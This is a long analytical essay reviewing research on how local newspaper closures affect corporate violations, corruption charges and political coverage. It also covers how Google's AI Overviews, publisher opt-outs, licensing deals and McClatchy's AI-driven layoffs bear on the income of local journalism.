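A local paper may be a poor watchdog over local companies, which buy its advertisements and employ its readers. Earlier researchers found that local papers slant their coverage towards local firms, and that papers near a DuPont plant were reluctant to criticise the company over a toxic chemical. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested whether companies nonetheless behave worse after the local paper closes.

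Researchers used a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies to link 26,450 violations to 10,647 facilities, such as factories, shops and mines, owned by publicly traded companies. Between 2003 and 2015, 33 daily papers closed near 1,357 of these facilities. The researchers compared the records of those facilities in the three years before and after a closure with the records of facilities elsewhere, including others owned by the same company. They found that violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2% after a closure.

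The 1.1% rise in violations and the 15.2% rise in penalties may well be one result in different units. Heese and colleagues interpret them as showing that violations became more serious as well as slightly more common, but there is a simpler explanation. In any one year, at least nine in ten facilities had no violations. The researchers used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, they first added one to every figure. When a facility goes from no violations to one, its violation figure therefore goes from 1 to 2, a rise of 0.69 on the logarithmic scale. If the fine is $15,000, about the median in the data, its penalty figure goes from 1 to 15,001, a rise of 9.6. The same event thus counts about 14 times as much in the penalty measure, and 15.2 is about 14 times 1.1.

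This also casts doubt on the researchers' estimate that each closure added about $1.2 million in penalties over three years. They report that their results hold up under a method better suited to data with many zeros, but they do not print the figures. It is reasonable to conclude that regulators penalised more facilities after closures, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

A larger problem is that the database contains only detected violations. Suppose the plants in a county commit 100 violations a year and regulators detect 20% of them, or 20. After the paper closes, violations rise to 140, but regulators have fewer newspaper stories to alert them and detect only 15%, or 21. Recorded violations rise by 5%, although actual violations rose by 40%. The database would also contain 21 violations if the plants still committed 100 and regulators detected 21% of them.

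Heese and colleagues reply that their figures are probably a lower bound, because they miss undetected violations. That holds only if regulators did not become better at finding violations after the closure. The researchers therefore checked inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, and found no significant change. This addresses the concern well for workplace safety violations, which make up 57% of the violations in their data. The check does not cover the environmental or fraud cases, which bring much larger penalties.

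Pollution data partly avoid this problem, because factories must report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency whether or not anyone has accused them of anything. Heese and colleagues found that releases at 862 reporting facilities rose by about 18% after a local newspaper closed. Many of these releases are legal, and a company could report them inaccurately, but the result does not depend on how hard regulators were looking. According to Matherly and Greenwood's summary, a 2021 study by Jiang and Kong found that polluters were less likely to be discovered after a local paper closed. If so, recorded violations understate the harm, as Heese and colleagues assume.

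Heese and colleagues found that the increase was concentrated in counties with a single newspaper and among companies that local papers had covered heavily, as one would expect if their coverage had been restraining those companies. Their own test with Craigslist adds little, because its arrival raised the chance of a newspaper closure by less than half a percentage point in their data, too weak a link to support a reliable estimate. The study also has only 33 closures, and 11 of them came in 2008 and 2009, when plants had other reasons to cut corners.

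### Corruption charges

In 2009 David Simon, a former Baltimore Sun reporter and creator of the television series The Wire, told a Senate hearing that the coming years would be "one of the great times to be a corrupt politician". Ted Matherly and Brad Greenwood tested that prediction in *No News is Bad News* (2023). They counted federal corruption charges in each court district from 1996 to 2018 and compared districts that lost one of 65 major daily newspapers with those that did not. They left out smaller papers because such papers rarely have the resources for investigations.

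After a closure, corruption charges rose by 6.8%, defendants by 6.0% and cases by 7.3%. Drug cases did not increase, so prosecutors had not become more active in general. Average sentences and fines for corruption stayed the same, which suggests that prosecutors had not started to pursue less serious cases either. In Brazil, where 65 dailies closed between 2011 and 2021, corruption cases rose by about 13%, although that result was borderline statistically significant.

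Prosecutions increase after a local newspaper closes, and Matherly and Greenwood suggest that this is because officials overestimate the paper's role in exposing corruption. The federal prosecutors they interviewed said that they get most corruption cases from the FBI and other agencies. The press usually publicises a scandal after investigators have found it. On this account, the paper deterred corruption mainly because officials did not realise this. When it closes, they think that nobody is watching, take more risks, and are caught by investigators who never depended on the paper.

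The evidence for that explanation is weak. Matherly and Greenwood also tested whether closures let worse candidates win office or removed a check on those already in office, and neither effect explained the increase. The timing also fits the explanation poorly. Charges were about 9% higher three years after a closure and about 14% higher after six. Yet in a sample of 1,383 cases, the earliest date in the charging documents was on average nine years before the charge. A typical scheme that led to charges three years after a closure would therefore have started about six years before the closure. Officials who were already corrupt may have become greedier or more careless, but the early part of the increase can hardly come from honest officials who turned corrupt when the paper closed.

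Court districts are also large, and some cover a whole state. If a newspaper's closure caused a 7% rise across its district, the rise near the newspaper would have to be much larger, but the data do not show where in the district the extra cases came from.

Matherly and Greenwood found no sign that new online outlets offset the effect of newspaper closures. They concluded the same about nonprofit newsrooms, which is stronger than their data support. Where a nonprofit newsroom opened, corruption charges and cases were roughly 4% to 6% lower, a difference nearly as large as the increase where a newspaper closed. The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so nonprofit newsrooms may have had no effect or may have made up for most of the loss.

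### Members of Congress whom papers barely cover

Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, studied differences in coverage between papers that stayed open. A newspaper covers a member of Congress more if more of its readers live in that member's district. In Missouri, 93% of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers lived in the state's north-western district, but only 18% of the Kansas City Star's did. People in the south of that district read the Star, so they learned less about the same representative.

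Snyder and Strömberg measured the overlap between newspaper markets and congressional districts, which they call congruence, on a scale from zero to one. The overlap is largely accidental, because city markets determine where newspapers sell, while courts and politicians draw the district boundaries. Moving from zero to one was associated with about 30% more voters being able to name a House candidate and about 10% more federal spending. It was also associated with 46% more appearances by the representative as a witness at congressional hearings, where members often argue for money for their districts. Districts usually differ by much less. A more typical difference of 0.24 would mean about 11% more appearances and 2.4% more spending.

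The results for voters are the most convincing because they also hold when officials redraw district boundaries, which can move a county into a district that its newspaper covers more or less, while the newspaper and residents stay the same. The effect on spending shrinks to between 3% and 5% in this test and is only marginally significant. Snyder and Strömberg think this is because much federal spending continues from earlier years. They found only weak evidence that coverage affects which committees members join, and they concede that their methods are weaker for representatives' behaviour than for voters' knowledge. Election turnout was less than one percentage point higher.

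More effort by politicians also doesn't necessarily mean less misconduct. A representative who brings home 10% more federal money pleases local voters, but other districts may pay for it, and the money may not be well spent. The study does show that politicians respond to the amount of coverage even when no newspaper opens or closes. But its data end in 2004, and the response may have weakened now that fewer people read a local paper.

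### Newer studies and other sources of information

Researchers have since studied many other outcomes, and Rebuild Local News lists several studies from 2025 that found harm after closures. In one, banks charged companies about 30 basis points more for loans, and in another, financial advisers committed more misconduct. Others found that institutional investors sold shares in local companies and that lenders refused more mortgages. The list needs some care, since it describes the 15.2% rise in penalties found by Heese and colleagues as a rise in environmental violations, when the figure covers penalties of every kind. A 2026 study on the list, by Nakhmurina, Munevar and Samuels, concerns papers that did not close. It found that fewer citizens took part in local decisions once governments no longer had to print official notices in newspapers.

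Companies sometimes fill part of the gap. According to W. P. Carey Magazine, White and Kim found that after a local paper closed, nearby companies made about a quarter more voluntary disclosures, such as forecasts and press releases, and were a tenth more likely to pay dividends. This may reassure investors, but companies are unlikely to disclose safety violations that nobody has noticed.

These similar findings are less independent than they seem. Most rest on the closure of US dailies in roughly the same two decades, and more than one study uses the Rocky Mountain News in Denver, which closed in 2009, as an example. If towns that lost a daily differed in some way that nobody measured, the same error could affect all of these studies. Journals also tend to prefer papers that find an effect. The evidence that closures do some harm is still good, because it draws on records that lenders, regulators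 and factories produce in quite different ways, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

### From closed newspapers to AI

If a newspaper closes because AI has cut its income, these results apply fairly directly. The harm from each closure may be smaller than in the past, because the studies cover dailies, and in one case only major ones, while most papers that close now are small. But borrowing costs and violations rose most where few other papers remained, and many more counties have few papers today.

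None of the studies estimates what happens when a paper keeps publishing with fewer reporters, for example after losing three of ten, but they offer some clues. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of Gao and colleagues' data, 152 had only stopped publishing daily. The researchers counted these as closures because such papers often cut their local coverage too, and leaving them out did not change the main result much. When Heese and colleagues added mergers and papers that had become weekly or moved online, they found a smaller effect. Together with the weak effect of mergers on interest rates, this suggests that the number of reporters at work in a county matters more than the number of newspapers.

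The harm may also begin before a paper closes. The closed papers that Gao and colleagues examined had published about 150 articles a year on local government budgets, then 130 in the year before closure and 80 in the year of closure, though many presumably didn't publish for all of that final year. If officials had already noticed the thinner coverage, comparing the years before and after closure understates the harm.

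None of the studies here covers reporters replaced by software. Gao and colleagues found that closures raised interest rates about as much in states with high internet use as elsewhere, but their data end in 2015, long before software could read a city's contracts and compare them with those of other cities. Such software might have helped in Bell, where the council approved the raises at public meetings and the Los Angeles Times obtained the contracts by asking for them. A program that collected the pay of every city manager in California would have put Rizzo at the top of the list years earlier. But residents had long suspected something, and a local activist, Christina Garcia, said they had tried and failed to interest the media. They needed someone with the time to check their suspicions and an audience that officials could not ignore. Software can now do much of the checking, but residents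 who use it still have to find that audience themselves.

Deterrence is a separate difficulty because, if Matherly and Greenwood are right, officials respond to what they can see. Everyone can see a newspaper close, but officials may not notice when a paper replaces two of its four reporters with software, or know how good the software is. A newsroom that became able to read every contract would deter nobody until it had published its first few stories from them.

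## AI search summaries and the income of news publishers

In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, a standard part of search in the United States. Local newspapers had lost advertisers to Craigslist before they lost readers. AI Overviews may reverse that order, because people can get an answer from the summary before visiting the newspaper that did the reporting.

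### How a search visit earns money

Suppose a woman searches Google to find out why the bridge near her house is closed, and clicks on a local newspaper's story. Her visit is part of the paper's referral traffic, which is visits that come through links on other services. Advertisers pay the paper a little for each page she opens. She may also sign up for its newsletter, start visiting the site directly, and eventually subscribe.

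Publishers earn very little from each visit. For example, a hypothetical news site that gets a million visits a month from search, with 1.5 pages per visit, would earn $18,000 a month if advertisers paid $12 per thousand pages. If one visitor in 10,000 took out a subscription at $120 a year, the site would also gain 100 subscribers a month, who would pay $12,000 over the following year. A 40% fall in search visits would immediately cost the site $7,200 a month in advertising. Subscription income would fall more slowly, because existing subscribers would keep paying while fewer new ones replaced those who cancel.

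An AI Overview can end this process at the first step. If the summary mentions that inspectors found a crack in the bridge, the woman may close the page without visiting an outside website, which is called a zero-click search. The paper then earns nothing, even if Google took the answer from its story. The summary does link to its sources, and Google argues that it helps people find useful pages. Comparing searches with and without summaries cannot establish whether summaries reduce visits to websites, because Google picks which searches get one. For example, someone who asks how many feet are in a mile might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

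### An experiment with hidden summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by deciding at random who saw the summaries. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome on a desktop computer, and they installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

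PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, describes the study's latest revision, from June 2026. Google produced a summary for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary averaged 0.37 clicks to outside websites, and people whose extension hid it averaged 0.62. The share of zero-click searches was 73% with the summary and 54% without it.

Agarwal and Sen wrote on the website ProMarket that summaries reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%, both relative to the group that did not see summaries. Hiding the summaries therefore increased clicks by about two thirds, not 40%. The rise in zero-click searches was 19 percentage points. The April draft gave 38% and 33%, so accounts based on it have slightly lower figures.

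The two groups behaved alike on searches for which Google produced no summary, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. They also made about the same number of searches, so fewer clicks per search meant fewer visits to outside websites overall. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably. Google thus seems to have kept its income from these searches while other websites lost visits, although the estimate for advertisements is less precise.

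The whole effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Summaries further down made no difference, perhaps because people had already seen the ordinary results or because Google puts summaries lower for different kinds of questions.

People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with Google than people who did not, and the two groups gave similar ratings to the quality of information and the ease of finding it. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. These results are reasonable evidence that the summaries did not make search much better. But a general rating on a five-point scale could easily miss a saving of twenty seconds per question, which people may value without thinking about it.

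The experiment also did not cover phones or measure anyone's income, and it counted clicks to all outside websites, not just news sites. But the basic result is unlikely to be a fluke. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, notes that a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%.

AI Mode may reduce visits further. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches by people using ordinary Google. Many in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed were probably the ones who disliked AI Mode least. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

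### Why Wikipedia lost only 5%

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia. Using difference-in-differences, they compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German or French, from December 2023 to December 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where AI Overviews became standard in May 2024. The German and French editions served as controls because most of their readers live in European countries that did not get AI Overviews by default until 2025.

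After May 2024, search visits to the average English Wikipedia article fell by 15.7%, while visits to its German counterpart fell by 10.8%. English articles therefore had about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had declined at the German rate. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month because of AI search summaries, but that roughly two thirds of the decline in English visits would have happened without them.

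Some people still quote the larger estimate of about 15% for the effect on Wikipedia, which comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), published in May. The figures of around 5% come from the October revision.

The gap between 5% and 40% arises mainly because the experiment measured the effect only on searches that showed a summary. The Wikipedia study measured the average effect on all search visits, including those from countries without summaries, from other search engines, and from searches that produced no summary. If 40% of visits come from the United States and 90% of those come through Google, only 36% could have been affected at first. A 40% loss on about a third of these would reduce the total by about 5%. Google extended the summaries to more countries during 2024, so a smaller share would then have been enough.

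The two results are therefore compatible, but other differences may matter too. Wikipedia ranks high in the ordinary results, and AI Overviews cite it often. Volunteers who install a research extension may use AI more readily than most people. In the April draft, Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries reduced clicks more among people comfortable with AI tools, so a sample with many such people would overstate the average effect.

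### Blocked crawlers and newsroom hiring

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) examines how publishers reacted before AI Overviews. It follows 30 large news sites, including CNN, the New York Times and the BBC. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, direct visits to these sites declined moderately while visits from search stayed about the same. Both fell after May 2024. Google also changed how it ranks websites that August, so AI Overviews may not be the only cause.

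About three quarters of these publishers tried to keep AI companies from collecting their articles. A website can do this with a file called robots.txt, which sets rules on which pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Zhao and Berman compared sites that blocked AI crawlers with sites that had not yet blocked them or never did. Within six weeks, the blocking sites had lost about 7% of their weekly visits. The result was similar, though less certain, in a panel of human users, so the lost visits were probably not just the crawlers' own.

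The loss of so many readers so soon after blocking is hard to explain. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers less often if theyblocked crawlers, and that people then thought of visiting those publishers less. But chatbots sent publishers few visitors at the time, and a ban on collecting text for training would hardly change a chatbot's answers within six weeks. Liu cites a study by Lin that found news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler. In Zhao and Berman's data, the loss was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. They found no loss among smaller publishers, so a local paper has little reason to fear the 7% loss.

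Zhao and Berman also found no sign that publishers had cut editorial hiring more than other hiring. Both kinds of job advertisement were becoming rarer, but after ChatGPT's release those for writers, editors and similar staff declined more slowly than those for other jobs at the same publishers. If a publisher goes from advertising 100 editorial jobs and 200 others to 80 and 120, the editorial share rises from 33% to 40% even though the newsroom is hiring fewer people.

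The finding is evidence against the idea that publishers quickly replaced writers with chatbots. It reveals little about the loss of income from search, which mostly came later, and does not show whether the new editorial staff covered court cases or celebrity news. Publishers did look for money in other ways. Advertising and tracking software on their pages increased by about 50% relative to large retail sites.

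### How much of the 40% fall AI Overviews explain

Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, found that Google Search referrals to hundreds of them fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's fall (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). This figure is the change in all Google visits over a year, so it has little to do with the experiment's 40%, which is the effect of a summary on a search that has one.

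AI Overviews appeared on 15% of US searches in mid-2025 and 43% a year later, according to figures from the measurement company Similarweb that Liu cites. If every search would lead to the same number of clicks without a summary, and each summary removes 40% of them, summaries would have reduced every 100 clicks to 94 in 2025 (a loss of 40% of 15) and about 83 in 2026. That is a 12% fall between the two years, less than a third of the fall that Chartbeat measured.

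| Share of searches with a summary | Clicks lost on each | Clicks in 2025 | Clicks in 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, then 43% | 40% | 94 | 83 | 12% |
| 18%, then 43% | 40% | 93 | 83 | 11% |
| None, then 43% | 40% | 100 | 83 | 17% |
| 15%, then 80% | 40% | 94 | 68 | 28% |
| 15%, then 43% | All | 85 | 57 | 33% |

The second row starts from a Pew Research Center study of March 2025, described by Fortune (2025), which found summaries on 18% of searches. The fourth row assumes that Google added summaries much faster to the searches that used to lead to publishers, and even then summaries account for less than three quarters of the fall. If a summary cuts a search's clicks to publishers by 40%, summaries could account for the whole fall only if they spread from no searches to every search in a single year. The calculation is rough, since Chartbeat's publishers are not all American and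 phone users may click less than desktop users. But AI Overviews alone are unlikely to account for the full 40%.

AI may be responsible for some of the rest in other ways. People who use AI Mode click less, and others ask a chatbot instead of searching. PPC Land reported on a study in which wider access to ChatGPT's search function reduced traditional searches by 9.4%. Publishers get few visits from questions that move to a chatbot. Liu cites research by Shi and colleagues in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Visits from ChatGPT are also less likely than those from Google to go to sites that depend on advertising.

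Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' falling traffic, because direct visits and searches for publishers by name had already been declining for some time. Zhao and Berman's data on direct visits support this argument, at least for large sites before 2025. However, newer Chartbeat data, reported by Southern (2026) in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, show that direct visits had grown, along with visits from links in private messages.

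### From lost referrals to lost income

A 40% fall in Google referrals reduces publishers' total pageviews by much less than 40%. Search engines now supply about 12% of North American publishers' pageviews (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*). If that is what remains after a 40% fall, search used to supply 20 pageviews for every 12 it supplies now. With the other 88 unchanged, the total has fallen from 108 to 100, or by about 7%. Search Engine Land reports similar Chartbeat figures for the previous year. From 2024 to 2025, publishers' weekly pageviews from Google Search fell by 34%, but their total weekly pageviews fell by only 6%.

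Similarweb's totals look worse. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, reported that US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. These can hardly be monthly totals, because CNN alone received 48.4 million visits from search in July 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*. They may be daily averages, which would leave the percentage unchanged.

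The starting date matters more, because November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, when far more people than usual follow the news. Abu-Fadel reported a 37% fall for the 50 largest US news sites since July 2024, but in that month a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the race. Chartbeat's data have the same problem. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reported a 33% fall in Google referrals in the year to November 2025 but only a 21% fall since May 2023, so referrals must have risen between May 2023 and November 2024.

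Projections from short periods deserve even more caution. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports a study by the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, in which Google referrals to eight publishing groups fell by 7.1% from one quarter of 2025 to the next. The forecast that Google will deliver half as many pageviews by late 2027 assumes the same fall every quarter.

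Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, publishers in Chartbeat's data with 1,000 to 10,000 daily pageviews lost 60% of their search referrals, while those with more than 100,000 lost 22%. Chatbots have not made up for the loss. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that they supply less than 1% of publishers' pageviews, even after visits from ChatGPT tripled in a year.

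How much income a publisher loses when visits from search fall depends on how it earns its money. The invented newspaper with an income of $5 million still gets most of it from print. Suppose its website earns $500,000 from advertising and a fifth of the site's visits come from Google. A 40% fall in those visits reduces the advertising income by 8%, or $40,000. If search also brings in 48 fewer new subscribers at $200 each, the total loss in the first year is about $50,000. That would hurt the paper, but much less than the $1.2 million it lost when its classified advertisers left. A digital startup with an income of $500,000, all from advertising, and half its visits from Google would lose $100,000 from the same fall, which is more than a reporter's salary. The online outlets that people hope will replace closed newspapers may therefore lose a larger share of their income than the newspapers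 that remain.

Reports of losses come mostly from publishers that depend on the web. Stereogum, a music site, blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising income. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes how Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Vox Media began to sell parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the collapse of search traffic. These companies had a strong incentive to blame something other than their own decisions, and two of the three years of Business Insider's decline came before AI Overviews. Still, it is at least plausible that lost visits led to lost jobs at these companies. Nobody appears to have shown the same link for local papers, where older advertising losses and the price of newsprint are still enough to explain most cuts.

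### Google's reply and searches for news

Google denies that its summaries are greatly reducing traffic to websites. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", as Digiday reported. She has also said the remaining clicks are of higher quality, because people who click after reading a summary really want to visit the page. The Pew study found that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared. Google called the study flawed and said it was based on a skewed set of searches.

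The criticism of Pew has some merit, since Pew compared different searches. It does not apply to the experiment, in which participants were randomly assigned to see summaries or not. Agarwal and Sen also tested the claim about quality. People who had seen a summary were no less likely to leave a website within ten seconds or return to Google with the back button, and they did not stay on the page longer.

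Reid's statement about aggregate traffic could still be true. If people make more searches every year, Google can send websites as many visits as before even if each search produces fewer. Visits can also move between websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit, a discussion site that the summaries often cite. A newspaper could therefore lose visits to Reddit even if the total stayed the same.

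News may suffer less than other kinds of publishing. Agarwal and Sen found a clear effect on informational searches, such as a question about a disease. They found no effect distinguishable from zero on navigational searches, in which people look for a particular website, though they had fewer of these. People who search for their local paper by name will probably still reach its website.

*Surviving the clickpocalypse*, an analysis of news searches by the marketing software company Scrunch, found that about 20% of searches with a summary led to a visit to a publisher, compared with 30% of those without. Most of this gap arose because searches that get summaries differ in kind from those that don't, so the summaries themselves would account for fewer than five of the ten percentage points, a loss of less than a fifth of visits. The analysis was not an experiment, and Scrunch has a commercial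 interest in the subject, but the result fits the idea that people who follow a running story want more than a paragraph.

Breaking news, such as live coverage of a fire or a trial, should be the safest from AI search summaries, because a summary written an hour ago may already be out of date. Investigations are more exposed. A reporter may need six months to establish the main finding, but it often fits into two sentences and stays true for years, so a summary can convey nearly all of it.

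The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports a survey of 280 media leaders from 51 countries. They expected search referrals to fall by another 43% over three years and hoped to make up for this with original reporting and video. If they follow through, the loss of search traffic could lead publishers that depend on subscriptions to do more watchdog reporting. By contrast, newspapers that lost classified advertising income to Craigslist cut political editors.

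### The right to opt out

Until 2026 a publisher could keep its articles out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or by removing the short descriptions under its links. Liu mentions a 2019 Google experiment in which a change similar to the second option cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews without a penalty in search. Google responded with a setting that it opened to some British sites in June and to all websites worldwide on August 31.

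Hardly any sites used the setting to opt out of AI Overviews. Liu studied sites that already blocked AI crawlers, since they seemed the most likely to opt out. A week after the setting opened, AI Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 such sites for which she had full records. By mid-November, the share of sites that the summaries never cited had not risen. Outsiders cannot see the setting, so Liu inferred its use from whether the summaries still cited a site, and she could have missed a publisher that withdrew only one section. She did find the expected break in citations for Zyppy, a marketing firm that announced it had opted out.

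Publishers have a good reason to stay in AI search summaries, because leaving gains them nothing unless their rivals leave too. If a newspaper withdraws its story about the bridge, the summary will draw on a television station's story instead. The newspaper then loses its link in the summary and still loses the readers who are satisfied with the answer. The link is worth little, though, as Agarwal and Sen found that links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks.

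An opt-out can still help publishers bargain. Google has no reason to pay for an article it can use for free, but a publisher can now threaten to withhold it. Liu expects the threat to work best for publishers that are hard to replace or that act together. A county's only newspaper is hard to replace in one sense, since nobody else reports on the council, but its threat would have almost no effect because Google would lose very little without summaries of council meetings. A group of several hundred local papers would have a better chance of being paid.

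The competition authority also requires Google to offer the choice for individual pages by March 2027. A newspaper could then keep an investigation out of the summaries while leaving its weather and sports pages in. This might suit accountability reporting better than the current setting, which covers at least a whole section of a website.

Lawsuits have achieved less so far. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, and the education company Chegg sued Google in 2025, arguing that Google forced them to supply material for its AI summaries as a condition of appearing in search. A US district court dismissed both suits in 2026, and both companies have appealed. As far as Liu can tell, neither has used the opt-out. The European Commission opened an investigation into the same practice in December 2025.

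### Who receives the licensing money

According to trade press reports from September 2026 that Liu cites, Google has invited about a hundred publishers and pays them when their material contributes to an AI answer. Their names are not public, and Liu could not observe the payments. The United States alone has thousands of newspapers, so the arrangement covers only a small share of publishers.

Agarwal and Sen expect licensing to favour large publishers, because small ones have little bargaining power. They also doubt that payments for each citation would make up for the value of a lost visit, because a visitor may become a subscriber, while someone who reads the summary may not notice which publisher did the reporting. Publishers could also come to depend on Google for income, which might make them hesitate to investigate it.

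Even a generous payment may not reach the reporters who do watchdog work. If Google paid the invented newspaper $50,000 a year, enough to cover its entire loss from search, the owner would still save money by closing the accountability desk. The payment would help the desk only if it kept the whole paper from closing, or if the owner wanted to keep the desk but could not quite afford it otherwise.

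Paying publishers per AI answer could even draw money away from investigations. Thousands of people ask every week when the recycling centre opens. Few people search for the details of an inflated road contract, and most who do search in the week the story appears. A publisher that wants to earn more from AI answers would therefore write more about routine information such as opening hours. The Illinois tax credit avoids this problem because it depends on how many journalists an outlet employs, though it does not require them to investigate anything.

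A licensing scheme could copy that condition, or pay more for facts that only one outlet has reported. Because the recipients of Google's current payments are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the money has kept any reporters in work. With a list of recipients, researchers could compare council coverage at paid and unpaid papers, as they could for the Illinois credit.

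## AI inside newsrooms: fewer reporters or cheaper investigations

On September 10, 2026, McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 US states, laid off more than 90 journalists and other media workers. Eight weeks later its executives presented a plan to rebuild the company around AI. Yet five of that year's Pulitzer Prize winners had disclosed using AI, several of them to get through more documents than their reporters could easily read.

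### McClatchy's layoffs and Project Catalyst

McClatchy's layoffs affected 17 publications. The union put the share of its McClatchy members who were laid off at 40% (The NewsGuild-CWA, 2026, *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers*), while Noveck (2026), in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, put it at about 30%. The count of 90 layoffs excludes editors and 13 papers without a union. The Idaho Statesman lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*.

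Many of the people who lost their jobs did accountability reporting. The Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter, the Charlotte Observer its only two investigative reporters, and the Kansas City Star a team that covered government. The local paper in Tacoma, Washington, no longer has anyone assigned to city hall, the county government or the schools.

Greg Farmer, the executive in charge of local news, explained the cuts in a staff memo: "We cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment." The owner of the hypothetical newspaper closed its accountability desk for the same reason, although residents lost far more than the paper saved.

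Farmer wrote that McClatchy had kept up its spending on local reporters for five years and measured the results. *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud* (Tofel, 2026) reports that consumer revenue fell by 41%, or about 10% a year. Tofel adds that spending on local news stayed flat while prices rose by a bit over 20%, so real spending fell by about a sixth. The drop in revenue is weak evidence that reporters do not keep subscribers, because revenue might have fallen faster without them.

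At an online staff meeting on November 6, McClatchy executives showed that paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors (the number of different people who visit its websites) by 39%, according to a recording described in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). The company's plan, Project Catalyst, puts AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) into its daily work and automates "non-core as well as core functions". The executives said little about local news, but the plan includes four new websites about true crime, the southern coast, the outdoors and college sport. Trend Hunter, a company McClatchy bought in 2024, is behind the sites. It uses AI to spot consumer trends and sells goods such as a $249 red-light cap for regrowing hair.

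McClatchy has lenders to pay before income from hair caps could fund a council reporter, as classified advertisements once did. It filed for bankruptcy in 2020 with $703 million of debt (Axios, *The Charlotte Observer's owner filed for bankruptcy*, 2020), and the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management then bought it for $312 million. Debt payments still consume much of the company's profit, according to its finance chief (Abu-Fadel, *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*, 2026). Even if the new sites make money, an owner that has just decided local reporting is unprofitable has little reason to spend the profit on it.

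### Whether AI cost the reporters their jobs

An anonymous source close to the executives' decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI and blamed "business performance in some areas". The source may have had a reason to deny AI's role. Union contracts at several of the papers restrict the use of AI to replace staff, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future*, so attributing the layoffs to AI would have risked a legal dispute.

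The denial fits what McClatchy's main AI writing tool did at the time. The "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's Claude according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, turns a finished article into summaries and other versions. It needs a reporter's article to start from, so it could not have replaced the city hall reporter in Tacoma.

However, "business performance" may include damage from other companies' AI. McClatchy's chief executive, Tony Hunter, blamed Google's AI summaries for about half of a 40% fall in web traffic, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*, though McClatchy was suing Google at the time. Some reporters may therefore have lost their jobs because AI reduced the company's income.

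McClatchy also told the union in Idaho that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages. That is hard to reconcile with its chief operating officer telling staff in November that Project Catalyst could provide cash "to keep the business afloat". Labour law may explain the difference. An American employer that says in negotiations that it cannot afford to pay may have to show the union its accounts, which gives companies a good reason to avoid saying so.

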